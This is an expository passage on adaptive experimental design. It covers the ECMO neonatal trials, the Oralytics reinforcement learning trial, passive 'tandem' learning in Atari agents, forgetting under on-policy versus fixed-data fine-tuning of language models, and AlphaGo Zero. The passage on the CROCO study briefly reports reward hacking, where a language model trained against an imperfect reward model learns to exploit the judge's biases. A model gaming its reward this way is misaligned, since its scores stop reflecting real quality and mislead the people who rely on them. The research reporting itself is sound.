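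Random draws assigned only the first ten of the trial's twelve babies. People often describe the trial as one baby on ECMO who lived, one on conventional treatment who died, and then ten on ECMO who lived, which is the right order but suggests twelve random draws. Bartlett and colleagues write in their abstract that eleven babies were "randomly chosen" for ECMO, although they explain later that the last two joined after the stopping rule had taken effect. Multiplying the chances in the table gives a probability of 1/22 for the ten draws. If the last two assignments had also depended on the urn, with chances of 11/12 and 12/13, the probability would be 1/26.

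The doctors did not know what was in the urn, which mattered because a doctor who knew the odds could have delayed enrolling a baby until they improved. Statisticians prepared the assignments in sealed envelopes, with the treatments coded as A and B, and did not know which code meant ECMO.

The design could easily produce so few conventional patients. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails, baby number *n* has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of conventional treatment, so the expected number of conventional patients among the first ten is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11, or about two. The chance of getting at most one is about 36%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. With three of each, the expected number would have been about three.

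### How twelve babies gave such different p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatments do not differ. In this trial, no difference means that the second baby would have died and the other eleven would have lived whichever treatment each received. Analysts who assume this can still disagree about which other results count as at least as extreme and which features of the trial to treat as given.

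| Calculation | All twelve random | Only ten random |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the urn and use Fisher's exact test | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| Follow the urn and count every allocation that puts all the survivors on ECMO | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| Follow the urn and count only the allocation that occurred | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Follow the urn, but take as given that one baby got conventional treatment | 0.62 | 0.58 |

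Fisher's test gives a probability of 1/12 that the one baby who died was also the one on conventional treatment. This calculation assumes that each of the twelve babies was equally likely to be the one on conventional treatment, but the urn made some more likely than others.

The second calculation uses the urn's probabilities. Two allocations put all eleven survivors on ECMO. The one that occurred has probability 1/26. In the other, the second baby also gets ECMO and dies, which has probability 1/78 because that death would have added a conventional ball and lowered ECMO's odds. The sum is 0.051. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that L. J. Wei, one of the rule's inventors, obtained the same figure. An analyst who thinks that an allocation without any conventional patients could not have shown a difference would leave out the second allocation and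 get 0.038, so this choice determines whether the result falls below the usual 5% threshold.

The last calculation gives a very different answer because it removes most of the evidence. Analysts can safely take the group sizes as given in an ordinary trial, where the sizes provide no evidence about the treatments, but here the sizes depend on the results. If the second baby had died on ECMO, the extra conventional ball would have made it less likely that only one baby got conventional treatment. Once an analyst assumes that only one did, it is no surprise that the baby who died was the one who got it.

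Calculating the p-value from the urn's rules, without fixing the group sizes, makes the most sense because the urn assigned the babies' treatments. Even so, the evidence is not strong. If a fixed random draw had assigned six babies to each treatment, and all six on conventional treatment had died while the other six lived, the p-value would have been 1/924. The urn may have spared several babies the worse treatment, but it removed most of the trial's ability to prove that the treatment was worse.

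### Why one control patient persuaded few

The comparison rests on the death of the one baby who received conventional treatment. Even if that treatment saved nine babies in ten, its only patient would still have had a one in ten chance of dying. Critics also pointed out, as Ware recounts, that this baby was the most severely ill in the study.

Bartlett and colleagues relied heavily on evidence from outside the randomised comparison. They wrote that more than 90% of babies who met their entry criteria had died in their unit before it began using ECMO. If the true survival rate without ECMO was 20%, the chance of eleven out of eleven babies surviving would be one in 50 million. They also counted eight more babies who received ECMO after the trial and lived. From 19 survivors out of 19, they calculated with 99% confidence that the survival rate with ECMO was at least 78.5%. They concluded that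 the study "proves" that ECMO improves survival.

That calculation is sound, but it concerns only ECMO. Its benefit depends on how many similar babies would have lived without it, and Ware notes that the Michigan team published no data on their earlier patients. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with the same kind of lung failure survived on a modified form of conventional treatment. A larger control group could have settled whether those babies were as ill as the ones in Michigan.

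The trial was also designed to choose a treatment, not to test a hypothesis. The team had checked that it would pick the better treatment at least 95% of the time if the survival rates differed by at least 40 percentage points and the better one was at least 80%. Because a design like this always picks one treatment, it would pick ECMO half the time if the two were equal, which Ware and a colleague described as a 50% false positive rate. Berry (1989), in *Comment*, a reply to Ware's paper, objected that this rate averages over results that never happened. It would be the same even if equal numbers of babies had received each treatment and all the deaths had been in one group, which would be strong evidence of a difference.

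### Boston and the United Kingdom

Ware and his medical colleagues decided that the Michigan data did not justify using ECMO routinely, and in February 1986 they began a trial at two Harvard hospitals in Boston. These hospitals had treated 13 babies with severe disease conventionally in 1982 and 1983, and 11 had died. The team worried that an ordinary trial with ten babies in each group might lead to eight or more deaths on conventional treatment.

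Their design changed the odds of receiving each treatment only once. They randomised babies in blocks of four, two to each treatment, until one treatment had four deaths. Every later baby would then receive the other treatment, until it had either four deaths or enough survivors to establish a difference between the two.

| Boston trial | Babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised to conventional treatment | 10 | 4 |
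| Randomised to ECMO | 9 | 0 |
| Given ECMO after randomisation stopped | 20 | 1 |

The p-value for the 19 randomised babies is 0.054 by Fisher's exact test. The trial as a whole gave a p-value below 0.05, and Ware concluded that ECMO increases survival. That conclusion relies on 20 babies who received ECMO when no patients were receiving conventional treatment. They were older when they joined, probably because more of them came from other hospitals. This difference seems more likely to have hurt ECMO's results than helped them, since four of the five conventional patients from other hospitals had died, compared with none of the five born in Boston.

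The most important result may be that six of the ten conventional patients lived, when only one or two would have been expected to from the hospitals' own records. A comparison with past patients would have overstated ECMO's benefit, which shows how risky it is to fill a gap in a control group with old records. The Boston result doesn't show that Michigan's estimate of the death rate was wrong, since Berry thought the Michigan babies had generally been sicker than those in Boston.

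*UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) tested whether a policy of referring babies for ECMO improved survival to the age of one without severe disability. According to *Pediatric ECMO Research*, the trial randomised whether newborns above a set threshold of respiratory failure were referred to one of five ECMO centres. The comparison therefore included the risks of moving a very sick baby and the possibility that a referred baby would not receive ECMO, as well as the effects of ECMO itself. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* summarises a later Cochrane review of four trials, which found that 77% of babies survived with ECMO and 44% with conventional treatment.

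Measuring outcomes at one year also fixed a weakness of the Michigan trial. An outcome can affect the next patient's assignment only if it is known before that patient arrives, so the Michigan trial counted a baby as a success once the lungs had recovered. Three of the eleven babies counted as ECMO successes had died by the time Bartlett and colleagues published, though each had led to another ECMO ball being added to the urn. One of the three died at 18 months, after a brain haemorrhage during treatment.

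### Whether interim results should decide a patient's treatment

The argument for shifting the odds is that patients are in a trial to be treated as well as to provide data. If early results favour one treatment, a rule that uses those results gives the next patient a better chance. Bartlett and colleagues thought their method "softened the ethical dilemma", but withholding ECMO from the one patient given conventional treatment still caused controversy.

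A common objection is that this compromise is hard to justify at any particular moment. By the tenth baby, the urn gave a 1 in 11 chance of conventional treatment. If the evidence justified those odds, it is hard to see why that baby should have faced any chance of the apparently worse treatment. Otherwise, the odds should have stayed even, which would have made the trial more informative. Ware gives this as a reason for preferring his design, which avoids a long period of very unequal odds. He also mentions statisticians who would keep the odds constant until randomising is no longer ethical, then stop.

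People disagree about when that point comes. Equipoise is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. An individual doctor may lose it after a few striking cases, but some ethicists argue that a trial may continue while the wider medical community remains divided. Ware calculated that, after the 19 randomised babies, the probability that ECMO was the worse treatment was about 1%, even ignoring earlier experience with conventional treatment. He thought it would be hard to defend randomising more babies, although the ordinary p-value was still slightly above 5%.

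Berry went further and argued that the Boston trial should never have randomised anyone to conventional treatment, because the Michigan results and the historical data were already convincing. On his view, the four deaths in Boston's conventional group resulted from an excessive attachment to randomisation. A defender of the trial could reply that a second trial was necessary because Michigan's control group was so small. The urn protected patients in the Michigan trial, but so many doctors found its results unconvincing that ten more babies received conventional treatment in Boston. Counting only the patients in one trial therefore makes shifting the odds towards the more successful treatment look better than it is. How much better depends on whether doctors would have accepted the historical evidence, and the surprisingly high survival in Boston's conventional group suggests they had some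 reason not to.

Both American trials also sought consent only after randomising, and only from parents whose baby had been assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues reasoned that conventional treatment needed no special consent, and that distraught parents should not have to consider an operation their baby might never get. But this kept the parents of babies assigned to conventional treatment unaware of the study, and Ware acknowledged that the practice raised difficult questions.

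### Oralytics, a learner inside a registered trial

The urn determined each patient's treatment once, and a wrong choice could be fatal. Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, makes many small decisions for each person. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, before the person's usual brushing time, an algorithm decided whether to send a message to their phone, making 140 decisions per person, each with its own random draw.

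The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling that takes into account whether it is morning or evening, how well the person has brushed over the past week, how many messages they have recently received, and whether they opened the app the day before. A linear regression model uses these facts to predict how much a message would raise the reward. The algorithm updated the model every Sunday, using data from everyone who had joined by then.

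The reward starts from brushing quality, measured in seconds. Maximising that measure alone could lead the algorithm to send too many messages, because a message that helps tonight may make the person more likely to ignore the next one. Since each choice affects later situations, the problem is not strictly a bandit problem. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treat these delayed effects as one of the main design challenges, since the algorithm also had to be simple enough to run reliably on sparse, noisy data. They kept the bandit algorithm and adjusted the reward to approximate a message's future effects.

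The designers had little data to work with. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes an earlier study that recorded how 32 people brushed over 28 days but sent them no messages. The study could show how much brushing varies, but not how messages affect it. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the team later tried the algorithm on ten people before the main trial.

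### Keeping the odds steady and bounded

If messages made no difference, the probability of sending one would stay random under ordinary Thompson sampling, as it does for tied options in a bandit, so a repeat of the trial could send far more messages or far fewer.

Oralytics avoids this with a smooth curve. Write *d* for the benefit of a message in some situation. The model gives a probability distribution for *d*, and the algorithm sends a message with probability

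π = E[ρ(*d*)]

where E is the average over that distribution. In ordinary Thompson sampling, ρ jumps from 0 to 1 as *d* passes zero, so π is simply the probability that *d* is positive. In Oralytics, ρ is a generalised logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually. As data accumulate and the distribution narrows around the true benefit, π approaches the height of the curve at that point. This holds even if the true benefit is zero, so repeated trials should end up with similar policies.

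The designer can also limit the assignment probabilities by setting the curve's lower and upper ends, for example at 0.2 and 0.8. Every situation then continues to produce some data with a message and some without, and no inverse probability weight exceeds 5. The urn had no such lower limit, so a tenth baby who drew conventional treatment would have needed a weight of 11, and that weight would have kept rising if the trial had continued in the same way.

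A tighter limit on how far the odds can shift favours reliable estimates over low regret. Niu and Ren (2026) derive this trade-off mathematically for experiments that change their odds once, in *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments*. A trial like Oralytics can explore much more than one in which babies could die, because a skipped reminder to brush does little harm.

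### When the software failed

Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their design in advance, including any algorithm that is part of the treatment. If engineers had changed the Oralytics algorithm whenever something broke, nobody could have said exactly what treatment the participants had received. The team therefore wrote backup rules before the trial and built a monitoring system that applied them automatically.

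Every morning the system prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that failed to get new instructions could continue with its last schedule. Phones did this on four days, when outages affected 23 or 24 people at a time. If the system could not build a schedule properly, it used a probability of 0.5 for each decision. This happened on three days, for at most five people. If some of a person's data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

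These rules also protect the analysis, because an analyst can still work out the assignment probability for each decision after an outage. Under the first rule, it is the probability that the algorithm used when it built the old schedule, and under the second, it is exactly one half. An engineer's improvised fix might have left no usable probability. Because of a separate fault, which the rules could not prevent, the data of seven participants were saved incorrectly, leaving 72 for the analysis.

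Before the trial, the team had settled the four facts, the form of the model and its starting values, the reward, the curve, the weekly updates and the backup rules. Only the model's estimates, and the probabilities that depended on them, could change during the trial, so a learner could run inside a designed experiment.

### Telling personalisation from chance

An algorithm that learns from noisy data will always appear to have found something, so Trella and colleagues checked whether the apparent discoveries of the trial's algorithm could have been luck. They built a simulator from the trial's data, removed any effect of messages in one situation, and simulated the whole trial 500 times. They compared the benefit the algorithm had predicted for that situation in the real trial with the benefits it predicted in the simulated ones. Li and colleagues' correction for bandit tests also reruns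 the algorithm with no effect present.

They examined 16 situations and highlighted three. On evenings when a person had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before, the algorithm's prediction that a message would help rose well beyond what chance produced in the simulations. On mornings when a person had been brushing almost ideally, had received more messages and had opened the app, it predicted that a message would not help, also beyond what chance produced. On mornings with poor brushing, more messages and no use of the app, the predicted benefit rose steadily during the trial, as it might if the algorithm were learning, but simulated trials without any effect produced very similar curves.

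This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm learned something about when to send messages. It is weaker than a formal test, because the comparison relies on reading graphs, and with 16 situations a 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm on average. It is also little evidence about individuals, because the algorithm used one model for everyone, so two people in the same situation had the same chance of a message. When the team simulated a separate model for each person, average brushing quality was 69.4 seconds, compared with 69.7 for the shared model. They took this as support for sharing, but a difference of 0.3 seconds matters little for dental health. The result mainly suggests that 140 decisions are too few for individual models to gain an advantage.

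The Oralytics trial had no group without the app to help show whether it improved brushing, because every participant received it (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024). The random draws let researchers compare moments with and without a message, but not this algorithm with a simple fixed schedule. Even a confidence interval for the average reward of a single run needs special methods, because another run of the same algorithm would have made different choices (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, 2026). Trella and colleagues left the trial's planned main analysis for later and said that a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, would start in spring 2025.

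### What regulators ask of adaptive trials

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators coordinate their technical standards, covers adaptive trials in its draft guideline E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* summarises the definition of an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on accumulating data from the trial's participants. E20 concerns confirmatory trials, which are meant to establish whether a treatment works.

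MedPath's *ICH Releases Draft E20 Guideline on Adaptive Clinical Trial Designs* lists four principles from the draft. The trial must fit into the drug's wider development programme, and its sponsors must plan it properly, control the chance of a wrong conclusion and produce reliable estimates of the treatment's effect. The Michigan trial would easily meet the definition, since its urn and stopping rule were in place from the start. It would have difficulty meeting the last two principles, because a single patient on conventional treatment gives almost no information about the size of the benefit.

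E20 is not yet a requirement. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and European comments were due by 30 November 2025. According to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, ICH's assembly adopted a different final guideline, on good clinical practice, in June 2026 and will next meet on 17 and 18 November, so E20 still appears to be a draft. Once ICH completes a guideline, the US Food and Drug Administration issues it as guidance to industry.

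Oralytics fits this framework less well because, as Trella and colleagues point out, its algorithm is part of the treatment itself. In most adaptive trials the algorithm is part of the experiment, and patients outside the trial never encounter it, but anyone who used the Oralytics app after the trial would also be using a learning algorithm. A confirmatory trial could assign people to the app or to ordinary care with fixed, even odds while the algorithm inside the app continued to adapt. This would be an ordinary randomised comparison, except that the algorithm learns from everyone who uses the app, so participants' results would no longer be independent of each other and the usual margin of error could be too small.

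## Two agents, one stream of data: does it matter who acted?

The Oralytics algorithm learned from messages it had chosen to send. Engineers could give the full record of those choices and their results to a second program that sends no messages itself. If only the content of the data matters, the second program should learn as much as the first.

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested a similar idea on kittens in 1963. For eight weeks, the kittens grew up in the dark except for three hours a day, which they spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked freely, and its movements carried the other one along, so both saw much the same scenes. The kittens that had walked could later tell a shallow edge from an apparent drop, but those that had been carried showed no sign of seeing the difference.

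In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens later passed tests with the first eye but failed them with the second. But other researchers had trouble replicating the 1963 result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave kittens that could not walk something interesting to watch, toy cars racing around a track, and these kittens learned to see depth. Attention may therefore have mattered more than control over movement.

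The passive kittens also lacked some information, because what they saw did not depend on how they moved their own legs. A computer program can receive another agent's complete record, including every action and its result, which allows a cleaner test of whether it matters who acted.

### Two Atari players, one set of games

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test with programs that learn to play Atari video games. They called it tandem learning, after the bicycle on which two people ride but only the front one steers. Both programs used Double-DQN, a 2016 method in which a neural network estimates the value of each possible action, meaning the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally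 a random one.

Only the active agent played to collect data. A buffer held its most recent million steps, and both networks trained on the same batches from it in the same order. The networks had the same architecture but started from different random weights. Training lasted 200 iterations of one million steps each, and after every iteration both agents played another 500,000 steps as a test. This is itself a designed experiment, in which the two agents differ only in their starting weights and in which of them chooses the actions.

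Across 57 games, the passive agent usually did much worse, although the active agent had learned from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. Some of these disagreements must be harmless, since many moves in a video game make no difference. Pong, for example, has only three actions, and they rarely have lasting consequences, so passive agents did better there.

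A second version of the experiment removed the difference in starting settings. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent in the usual way and made an identical copy. They then stopped training the original but kept it playing, and trained the copy on those games. The copy already played well and would have continued to do so without further learning. At first, its data also came from a policy identical to its own. Yet its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

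### How an overestimated action escapes correction

An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the active agent has met a certain situation 1,000 times and nearly always moved left.

| Action | True value | Times taken | Active agent's estimate | Passive agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 980 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Fire | 4 | 10 | 3 | 5 |

Both agents have the right value for moving left, an action that appears constantly in the data, and both are wrong about the other two actions. The active agent's errors do no harm because its estimate for left is still the highest. The passive agent will move right whenever it plays and lose 4 points of value each time.

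If the active agent had overestimated the value of moving right in this way, it would have started moving right and getting about 6. Training on those results would have lowered the estimate until left looked best again. The passive agent makes its mistake only in test games, which it never trains on.

Ten records of moving right may be too few to teach a neural network that the move isn't worth 12. They would help a lot if the agent kept a table with a separate entry for every situation and action. A neural network has no separate entries, so adjusting it to fit the 980 records of moving left also changes its estimates for right and fire. Ostrovski and colleagues argue that such errors can persist however long the training lasts.

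Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The same selection effect makes a winning headline's measured click rate too high. If a situation has five rarely taken actions, and each has a 10% chance of an estimate above the best action's, the chance that at least one misleads the agent is 41%. A wrong move can also lead to situations that the active agent seldom reached, where the estimates are likely even worse.

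On this account, a small amount of the passive agent's own play should help a lot, because it would include the actions that the agent overestimates. In the example, if a tenth of the records came from the passive agent's own play, more than 100 would show a move to the right, instead of 10. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by letting both agents play and training one of them on a mix of their data. When 10% to 20% of the mix was its own data, that agent closed much of the gap, and when half was, it closed the gap completely. But acting corrects only the errors that an agent's own play exposes, so even a program that trains by self-play can keep some errors.

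### Tests of three suspected causes

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes: the way the agent updates its estimates, the data, and the neural network.

Double-DQN does not wait for the end of a game to judge a move. It trains the estimate for an action towards a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the best next action

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target contains one of the agent's own estimates. Bootstrapping can spread errors. For example, the passive agent's estimate of 12 for moving right would also inflate the values of earlier actions that lead to this situation.

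To test bootstrapping, the team trained the passive agent on the same targets as the active agent. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but its play improved only slightly. In another test, the team took a copy of a good player and trained it to predict the actual score that followed each recorded move, which involves no bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate, but its play still collapsed. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. The second test also shows that a model that fits a record well can still act badly, because the agent's predictions were accurate for the recorded moves and it failed by choosing others.

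The data the passive agent learned from made a large difference. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent came closer to matching its performance. Random moves also hurt the active agent, which itself narrows the gap. But more randomness also helped the passive agent when the acting player was frozen and its skill could not change. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, does not lead the active agent to try new actions, and it had no substantial effect.

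Variety also mattered more than quantity. A copy that trained on an endless supply of new games from one frozen player collapsed faster than a copy that trained on a fixed set of a million steps. The fixed set came from a period when the original was still learning, so it contained the choices of many slightly different players. Training a copy more often on the same data made it worse, so too little training does not explain its poor performance.

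In the most informative test of the network's role, the passive agent shared some of the active agent's five layers and trained only the rest. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent played, and when it trained only the last layer, it did as well as the active agent. Another test trained the passive network to match the active network's estimates for every action, including those the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the performance gap between the two agents and closed it in some games. The team also varied the width and depth of the networks, but we can conclude little from that test because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about which of these helps.

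The best explanation therefore involves both the data and the network. The record contains little data on actions that the active agent rarely took, and the network's estimates for those actions are poor.

### Large records, cautious methods and imitation

Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks of this kind, is unstable on almost any fixed set of data. If they are right, offline learning would be nearly hopeless without special precautions. But they studied only a few algorithms, most of them designed for agents that act, and other work gives reasons for more optimism.

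A year earlier, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had reported strong results from offline learning on Atari games. Their data covered an entire training run of 200 million steps, whereas the passive agent in the tandem experiments drew on only the latest million. Ostrovski and colleagues suspected that this explained the difference in results. Giving their passive agent a larger buffer helped somewhat but mostly delayed its decline, so the explanation remains unproven. The choice of algorithm may also matter. One that had done well in the earlier study was much better than Double-DQN as a passive learner in some games and worse in others.

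Researchers have also designed offline algorithms that are cautious about actions with little data. A simple version subtracts from each estimate a penalty that shrinks as the number of records *n* grows. With a penalty of 20/√*n*, the passive agent's estimates in the example become about 9.4 for left, 5.7 for right and −1.3 for fire, so it correctly moves left. Other methods keep the agent close to actions that are common in the record, or use a learned model of the game to fill in missing data. However, a cautious agent may miss a good action. If moving right were really worth 12, this agent would still move left, and it could not discover its mistake without acting.

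A designed dataset could avoid the problem in the example by including each action about 333 times. The tandem experiments show that data can be good enough for the agent that produced them but inadequate for another agent with different errors. They do not show that a learner's data are better than designed data, because they included no such dataset.

In a long game, though, the designer would have to know which situations to include. If reaching a situation takes 20 correct moves in a row, with three actions available each time, random play gets there about once in 3.5 billion attempts. A learning agent can get there by improving, and it then collects data about the situations that good players meet, which nobody could easily have listed in advance.

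Passive training can even teach an agent how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert that first tested how things affected each other and then used what it found. When these agents were free to act, they could discover and use causal links that never appeared in their training data. Imitation avoids the problem in the table because the agent copies recorded actions and doesn't need estimates for actions that weren't recorded. However, the agents still had to act, using the method they had learned, to find out about each new case.

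### Language models and the skills they lose

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text that people wrote. This is passive training on an enormous scale, and it clearly works. Who acted matters more when developers later adapt a model to a particular task. The prompt is then the situation, and the model's answer is the action.

Developers mainly do this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a fixed set of good answers, often from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the data are on-policy. A program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

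In *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared how much models forget under the two methods. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generated the fixed answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy across the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

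The table gives results for the two largest models. In each cell, the first number is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Trained task | Llama 8B, fixed answers | Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | Qwen 7B, fixed answers | Qwen 7B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
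| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Number puzzle | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Fine-tuning a model on fixed answers can severely weaken its other skills. Before training, the Llama 8B model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a test of ordinary conversation. It won none after fine-tuning on fixed answers to the number puzzle, but 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle.

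Unlike the passive Atari agent, which failed at the task itself, the language models learned their new task from fixed answers, sometimes better than with reinforcement learning. But they lost skill at other things. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, reduced this forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

### Why a model's own answers protect old skills

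Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning differ in more than the source of the answers, so Chen and colleagues tested the other differences one at a time. Removing the training objective's usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. Using a simpler algorithm that weights the answers differently generally reduced the gains, but forgetting stayed low. The most likely remaining explanation for the low forgetting was that the model trained on its own current answers.

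They explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*y*) log [P(*y*) / Q(*y*)]

Fine-tuning on fixed answers reduces KL(target ‖ model), a sum over all possible answers *y* in which each answer is weighted by how often it occurs in the target. Reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty, reduces KL(model ‖ target), which weights each answer by how often the model already gives it. Suppose the target gives some answer half the time and the model gives it once in 10,000 attempts. That answer adds about 4.3 to the first sum and almost nothing to the second. Fine-tuning on fixed answers can therefore change the model a lot, while reinforcement learning mostly adjusts the balance among answers the model already gives.

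Which method forgets less depends on the starting point. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that training had to move towards a new task. Training on fixed answers lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, while reinforcement learning left it largely intact. But with a single curve, reinforcement learning lost slightly more, 0.70 compared with 0.64. It also began to forget in the two-curve version when the new task was far from anything the model could already do. The theory is therefore more of an intuition than a proof. It assumes, too, that both methods aim at the same target, whereas in the main experiments the fixed answers came from a different model.

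### How fresh the answers must be

Training a model on answers it wrote earlier is not enough to prevent losses on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also had each model write answers before training began, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on those. When the smallest Llama model was trained this way on general knowledge, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost with another model's answers. With reinforcement learning, it lost 0.3. The copy of the frozen Atari player had a similar problem, because its data also came from a policy that matched its own only at the start.

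Fresh answers helped even without reinforcement learning. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run. This is the closest equivalent to the tandem experiment, because one model learns from what another wrote while improving. The passive models gained only slightly less than the active ones and forgot only slightly more. For these tasks, which model acted seems to matter less than whether the answers stay close to what the learner would write at that stage. A developer could try to build such a sequence of answers in advance, but would need to predict fairly well how the model will change.

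Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, found that data can become outdated faster than this. To get models to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning, they had a model write eight solutions to each problem and trained it on those that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, or word pieces. With new solutions at every step, a model with 7 billion parameters cut its average solution length on five tests from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, while its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 72.8%. When the team instead collected enough solutions for 50 steps at a time, solutions on one of the tests became only modestly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

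The Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing* probably went about 100 steps or more between new sets of answers without much forgetting. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but they also give no general rule for how often to collect new data. The way a model picks its words can also matter. When Zhao and colleagues made their model choose its most likely words more often while writing training solutions, the solutions became too short and accuracy fell, sometimes to the point of collapse. They attribute this to a mismatch between the policy that wrote the data and the one they were training.

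Many researchers now accept that fresh data reduce forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models can keep learning, describes this as a notable advantage of on-policy training. However, most of the direct evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and from tasks where a program can check the answer.

Results are less clear when the score comes from another model. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers, scored by a separate reward model. The model improved in 10 of 14 combinations of language and training method, by up to 3.6 points, when it trained on pairs it had written before training. It gained at most 1.7 points from pairs written by a different model, but that model had only 3 billion parameters, so its answers may simply have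 been worse.

They also found that training a model on its own old answers need not cause much forgetting. Training on pairs of these answers did little harm, while ordinary fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring ones lowered the smaller model's Italian score by more than 10 points. This suggests that the training method matters as well as the source of the data. But the fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times higher, which could account for much of the damage.

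In Danish, the team compared fixed pairs with pairs that the model kept writing during training. The fixed pairs raised its score by about 0.6 points, while the fresh ones changed it by no more than 0.2. The test was small, with fewer answers per prompt in the fresh condition, and the researchers call it only suggestive. They attribute the result to a form of reward hacking, in which a model that keeps writing for the same imperfect judge learns to exploit the judge's biases. A fixed dataset limits this because the model cannot write new answers to suit the judge. The same feedback that corrected the active Atari agent's mistakes can therefore reinforce a language model's mistakes if the reward is wrong, a risk that also applies to products that learn from users' live reactions.

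## Go programs: millions of games and the positions they missed

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules decide the winner, so a program that learns by playing has no biased judge to exploit. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so any collection of games includes only a tiny fraction of them. When a program generates its own games, its moves determine which positions it can learn from.

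### How AlphaGo Zero made its data

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go from the rules and its own games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The program's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network started with random weights, so at first its moves were random.

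Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average value the search has found after that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Like the bonus in UCB1, *U* is larger for moves that the search has tried less often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path.

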